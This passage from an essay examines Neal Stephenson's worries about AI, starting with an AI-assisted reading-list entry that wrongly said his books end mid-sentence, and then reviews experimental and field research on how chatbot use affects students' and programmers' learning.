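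In *A Remarkable Assertion from A16Z*, Stephenson thanked the firm for the recommendation and admitted that people had argued about his endings for years. He could see why *The Diamond Age* and *Seveneves* might frustrate readers who like a firm conclusion. But anyone can check whether a book stops in the middle of a sentence. He thought that by far the most plausible explanation was that an AI had written the entry and someone had pasted it in without checking, which would account for the misspelling and some oddities of style. He thought it less likely that a person had relied on a cut-off pirate copy or a bad translation.

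He then imagined the next generation of LLMs learning the error from the website of a seemingly authoritative firm and passing it on to the generation after that. In a hundred years, he would be known as an obscure dadaist who thought it was cool to stop his books mid-sentence. This seems unlikely in his case, because those LLMs can also learn from his rebuttal and the long discussions that followed it. But a little-known author might never see the mistake, and then nothing online would contradict it.

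A reader of Stephenson's post used an LLM to help trace the entry through the list's public edit history. The first version, from July 2025, was AI-generated. It called his endings "notoriously abrupt, like a segfault in the middle of your favorite function" (a segfault is an error that crashes a program). It had no misspellings and didn't mention stopping mid-sentence. The reader concluded that a person had replaced the programming joke with a literal claim, and that somebody had later shortened the text and added the typo. The reader blamed one case of human laziness followed by "two doses of human carelessness".

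The edit history shows that the false sentence wasn't in the AI's first draft, but it doesn't prove who wrote it. A commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, pointed out that the note on the change that introduced it reads only "stephenson", according to the discussion reproduced by frontpage. Whoever made the change could have asked an AI for a new version. The sentence may also have been a joke, since a16z's list later recommends the Baroque Cycle to people who don't like Stephenson's science fiction, saying "it has endings!"

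If the reader is right, Stephenson mistook the work of careless people for a machine's. He is an experienced novelist and was reading about his own books, so other readers can hardly expect to do better by instinct. That makes Cowen's objection harder to dismiss. The edits also fit what Stephenson says about the permanence of words on a screen. The AI's remark about abrupt endings fairly summarized a common complaint, but it stayed in through repeated revisions and ended up false. Someone starting from a blank page might never have mentioned endings.

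The commenters' reaction gives his view of readers some support. a16z had introduced the list as books somebody on the team had read and loved. When people in the frontpage thread saw that AI had drafted the descriptions, one asked why nobody had cared enough to write a few sentences about books they loved. Another found the list less interesting because anyone could get one just as good by asking an LLM. These objections match Stephenson's arguments about communion and supply. But several people in the thread plainly disliked the firm already, and some thought the prose was awful whoever had written it.

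On 18 July 2026, Stephenson wrote in *Updates to Two Previous Posts*, on Graphomane, that he had only just discovered "a very reasonable response" from Matt Bornstein, whom he calls the author of the piece. Bornstein had posted it the day after Stephenson's complaint. Stephenson also recommended Bornstein's writing about AI. He doesn't say who wrote the disputed sentence or withdraw his theory that it was an AI. But a named person now answers for the text. That may matter more for a reading list than who made the microdecisions, because its users need someone to have checked it more than they need communion with its author. Still, Stephenson took more than seven months to find the response, and he had more reason than most readers to look for it.

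The same post also includes some AI-assisted research. Stephenson had written about Zéphirin Carrière, a French priest and physicist who experimented with cracking whips in the 1920s, but had been unable to learn much about his life. A reader named Scott Fox looked into it with help from Google's Gemini, and Stephenson published what Fox sent him. The account refers to "historical records and biographies" without naming any, and Stephenson doesn't mention checking it. He does tell readers that Fox used Gemini, whereas a16z's readers had to search an edit history to learn that an AI had been involved.

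## Does the research support him?

In his San Francisco talk, Stephenson cited one study in support of his fears, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), which had been public for only eight days. The researchers recorded students' brain activity while they wrote essays with and without AI. Stephenson said the results weren't very surprising but that it was valuable to see "hard data". The data are weaker than he supposed. Experiments that test what people have learned support him better, at least about students who have AI do their work for them.

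### What the brain recordings show

The researchers recruited 60 students from five universities around Boston, according to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* The students had 20 minutes to write a short essay on a question such as whether we should always think before we speak. One group used ChatGPT, another used Google without its AI answers, and the rest had no internet. Fifty-four students, 18 in each group, wrote three essays this way. Eighteen of the 54 returned for a fourth session, in which the ChatGPT group and the group without internet swapped conditions.

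Everyone wore a cap of electrodes that picked up tiny voltage changes from the brain, a method called electroencephalography (EEG). The researchers used these readings to calculate "connectivity", a measure of how closely the signals at different electrodes were related. Connectivity was strongest in the unaided writers and weakest in the ChatGPT users, who also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting them. According to a summary on the website Empirical Economics of AI, 83% of the ChatGPT users couldn't quote their essay accurately, compared with 11% of those who wrote unaided. In the fourth session, former ChatGPT users showed more connectivity than before, but less than people who had worked unaided from the start.

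More brain activity doesn't by itself mean more learning. Kosmyna told Scientific American that high connectivity may mean someone is deeply engaged, or that they are thinking inefficiently or feel overwhelmed. Someone doing long division by hand probably works harder than someone with a calculator, but only a later test can show whether the effort made them better at division. Kosmyna also said her study did not show "dumbness in the brain", but Stephenson, in the talk that cited it, called the present state of education "brain-stunting".

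The study also has statistical problems. In their *Comment on* the paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a design like this needs about 159 participants. They point out that Kosmyna's team ran up to a thousand statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without explaining how they chose them, and that the paper contradicts itself on which group quoted better in the fourth session. They also note that students in that session were returning to a topic they had already written about, which could have changed how hard they had to think.

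The difference in quoting is too large to dismiss easily, even with 18 people per group. But Stanković and colleagues doubt that reciting a sentence is a good test of learning. They also note that the Google users quoted as well as the unaided writers. Using an outside tool doesn't seem to be enough to cause the problem. ChatGPT users may have felt less ownership, they suggest, because they had written less of the essay. The safest conclusion is that people don't remember sentences they didn't compose. That fits Stephenson's reasons for writing slowly, but it falls well short of showing that AI stunts the brain.

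A Norwegian study of handwriting has a similar limitation. Ruud van der Weel and Audrey van der Meer recorded the brain activity of 36 university students who wrote words by hand or typed them with one finger. They found more widespread connectivity during handwriting and concluded that it would help children learn. In a published reply, Svetlana Pinet and Marieke Longcamp objected that the experiment hadn't tested learning, and questioned the comparison with one-finger typing. The study also doesn't quite match Stephenson's advice, because the students used a digital pen on a touchscreen and he tells readers to avoid writing on glass.

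### When AI does the work

Few studies show how AI affects learning. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues published a Stanford review based on a repository of 1,686 papers about AI in education. Only 52 of the papers had strong evidence of cause and effect. The reviewers distinguish between using AI to produce work, such as a draft or a homework answer, and using it to understand something. Students who have AI produce the work can do worse when they later work without it. Results are better, though still mixed, when students use AI to study.

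*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), the best-known experiment on this, studied about a thousand high-school students practising mathematics in Turkey. Some had a chatbot that would give them answers, some had a version that gave hints based on teachers' guidance, and some had no AI. Students with the plain chatbot did much better on the practice problems, but then scored 17% lower than the students without AI on a closed-book exam. The hints largely prevented this loss, but students who had them did no better on the exam than those without AI. The students who did worse after using the plain chatbot didn't realise they had learned less. Stephenson thinks people develop through failure, which these students didn't experience until the exam.

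Experienced adults can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin ran an experiment for Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and reported it in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They paid 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none had used before. Half could consult a chatbot that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the chatbot averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The chatbot didn't save a significant amount of time either, partly because some people spent a long time writing questions for it.

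Shen and Tamkin's explanation is close to Stephenson's. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and their advantage was largest on questions about finding faults in code. But running into errors wasn't enough. Four people who kept asking the chatbot to fix or check their code averaged 24%, less than the 39% scored by the four who had it write everything. Seven others who asked it only about concepts and corrected their own mistakes averaged 65%, about the same as the people without AI.

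These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the chatbot, so the higher-scoring groups may have done better partly because they had better programmers. If the pattern is real, Stephenson is right that people learn by getting themselves out of trouble, but wrong that AI always gets them out of it first. The experiment also supports his point about the temptation to use AI. In an early pilot, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did in a second pilot with stricter instructions.

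There is also evidence of the same effect in ordinary study, which an hour-long experiment may not resemble. In *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, Walker and colleagues describe research by Rismanchian and colleagues on an online mathematics platform that American schools and colleges use. The data cover 3.2 million interactions over ten years. Some of the platform's practice problems are plain text, which a student can paste into a chatbot, while others depend on graphs, which were harder to enter. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the text problems than on the graph problems, and they also did relatively worse on text problems in supervised tests. A general decline in students' ability or effort would not easily explain these differences, because it should have affected both types of problem.

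### When AI does the teaching

Research gives less support to Stephenson's doubts about AI as a tutor. In a 2025 experiment by Greg Kestin and colleagues, first-year physics students at Harvard learned more in less time from a specially designed AI tutor than from an interactive class. An ordinary chatbot can help too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes had 211 American undergraduates study an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay about it. Students who used traditional sources learned a good deal in one session, but those who could use AI learned about a quarter more and still had an advantage a week later.

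The students also wrote an essay without AI a week later. Contractor and Reyes report that those who had mainly used AI to explain concepts improved more, while the others had produced better essays with AI's help but lost that advantage when they wrote alone. This difference fits Stephenson's argument, though the students chose how to use the AI and may have differed in other ways.

It is less clear that a good tutor has to make students struggle. Walker and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Cao and colleagues gave 199 American college students feedback from an AI. Some students immediately got the correct answer with an explanation, while others got encouragement and hints first. Those who got the answer immediately did better on the test afterwards, but those who got hints first reported more effort and a greater sense of independence. Another experiment found no significant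 benefit from making students attempt a task before they could use AI.

That casts some doubt on the study modes that AI companies now offer, and on the Primer as a model. The Turkish results may differ because teachers supplied the guidance there, while an AI wrote the hints in Cao's experiment. If the AI's hints didn't help students understand the problem, they only delayed the answer.

Whether an AI tutor helps students can depend on the rules for using it. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues, who added an AI tutor to a mathematics program for American middle-school students. The tutor produced a significant gain on the practised material only when students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Stephenson's handwritten exams might have a similar effect.

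The reported benefits of AI tutoring are also likely to be overstated, because researchers and journals are more likely to publish successes than failures. NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, quotes a review of meta-analyses, which are studies that combine the results of earlier ones. The reviewers found severe publication bias in the research on AI and learning. A journal has retracted one meta-analysis that reported benefits from ChatGPT, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*. These problems make a large average benefit hard to believe, though they don't show that AI tutors fail. Walker and colleagues found that some gains lasted up to a week, but there is no good evidence yet on whether they last much longer.

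### Thirty months in a Chinese county

Stephenson's prediction about a whole generation is much harder to test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure whether people acquire a skill, but only on a small scale, while records of AI use cover far more people but don't show what they have learned. The paper does not treat the existing evidence as proof that AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

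The closest thing to a test came a month later, in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026). The researchers analysed up to 30 months of homework and exam records for 26,811 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in one county in central China. About 80% of the students said they had started using AI by June 2025, and the researchers compared changes in their results with changes among students who never started.

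Six months after students began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18% and their average time on an assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. But their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Students who had used AI for two years or more also scored 24% lower on high school entrance exams and 18% lower on university entrance exams.

The losses were concentrated among students who appeared to be having AI do their homework. After more than five months of AI use, 81% of users were finishing assignments faster than the quickest students without AI. They got excellent homework marks and very poor exam results. Users who still spent as long on homework as non-users did about as well as non-users in exams. Strömberg and colleagues conclude that these students learned as efficiently as anyone else. Good AI tutors were available to everyone, often free or cheap,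 but most students preferred a chatbot that gave quick answers.

This is the strongest evidence for what teachers have been telling Stephenson, but the effect is large enough to invite some suspicion. It is 1.4 standard deviations, or 1.4 times the typical spread of scores. Demombynes, in the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, calls that extraordinarily large for education research and compares it with a gain of 0.31 from a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria. Part of the difference is technical, because averaging across subjects narrows the spread, and the effect is about half as large within a single subject. It is still surprising, because the time students saved on homework was only 5 or 6% of their weekly study time. The researchers suggest that these students were probably using AI for other schoolwork too, and may have got less out of lessons because they hadn't practised.

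Nobody assigned these students to use AI, and they reported their own starting dates. Something else may have led some of them both to use AI and to do worse at school, such as parents leaving to find work elsewhere, an example Demombynes gives. That can't explain most of the result, since only five students who weren't using AI declined as much as the average AI user. The two-year figures are less certain than the monthly ones because they depend on students who had started by the middle of 2023, when few in the county were using AI, and early starters may not be typical.

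Even taken at face value, the results don't describe a generation of Eloi. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that by June 2025 AI had lowered the average exam score across the county by 9.9%. That would be a serious loss, but most students could still do most of what they could do before. The harm to individual users also seemed to be shrinking. Students who had used AI for five months were about 25% behind in early 2023 and about 16% behind in mid-2025, perhaps because students or teachers were adapting. The county average was still getting worse because so many more students had started using AI.

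The results also complicate the idea that AI will mainly hurt students who don't want to learn, because the best students in the Chinese county lost the most. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, gives the idea some support. Practice that looked AI-assisted was associated with slower improvement among most users, but not among those connected to elite competitions that forbid AI. Perhaps the competitions gave them a reason to keep practising properly, or perhaps only people who had practised properly got that far. The Chinese students also faced demanding exams, so having a test to prepare for can't be the whole explanation.

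Nobody has shown that the loss is permanent. The Chinese researchers didn't test whether students recovered after giving up AI, and ChatGPT has existed only since November 2022, so no study could have followed the first schoolchildren to use it far into adulthood. There is even less evidence for Stephenson's fear that adults will lose skills they already have. *PAUSE* cites a study of 666 people by Gerlich, in which heavier users of AI tended to do worse on critical thinking, but that may be because people who dislike thinking hard use AI more. Anthropic's experiment didn't test whether people lose existing skills, because its programmers were learning something new.

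### Better machines

In 2024, Stephenson complained that LLMs gave confident wrong answers to sums and merely produced sentences that sounded accurate. He had a point, because predicting one fragment of text after another doesn't guarantee that a sum is right. But his remark about arithmetic is no guide to what AI can do now. An LLM's predictions can be very good, and it can also run a calculator or submit its reasoning to a program that rejects invalid steps. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*

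His remark about sentences that sound accurate has held up better. No program can verify every claim in a history essay or a reading list the way a proof checker verifies a theorem. An LLM can look up sources and often correct itself, but it can still write something false in the same confident tone as something true.

Stephenson's complaint about unreliable tutors and his worry about the "mid-sentence" error both weaken as chatbots make fewer mistakes. His argument about learning is unaffected, because a student who copies an answer misses the same practice whether the answer is right or wrong.

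Chatbots could already do much schoolwork well when Stephenson was complaining about their arithmetic. Strömberg and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation in which two Chinese models answered around 90% of school homework and practice questions correctly. The students who relied on such tools got high homework marks because the answers were usually right. More accurate answers would have raised those marks further without giving the students any more practice for the exam.

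The AI's accuracy does affect how much a missing skill matters. Shen and Tamkin worry about programmers who can't understand code, because someone has to catch the AI's errors. If AI makes fewer errors, or other software catches them, employers will have less need for people who understand code. But the programmers who let the chatbot write everything would still not have learned Trio.
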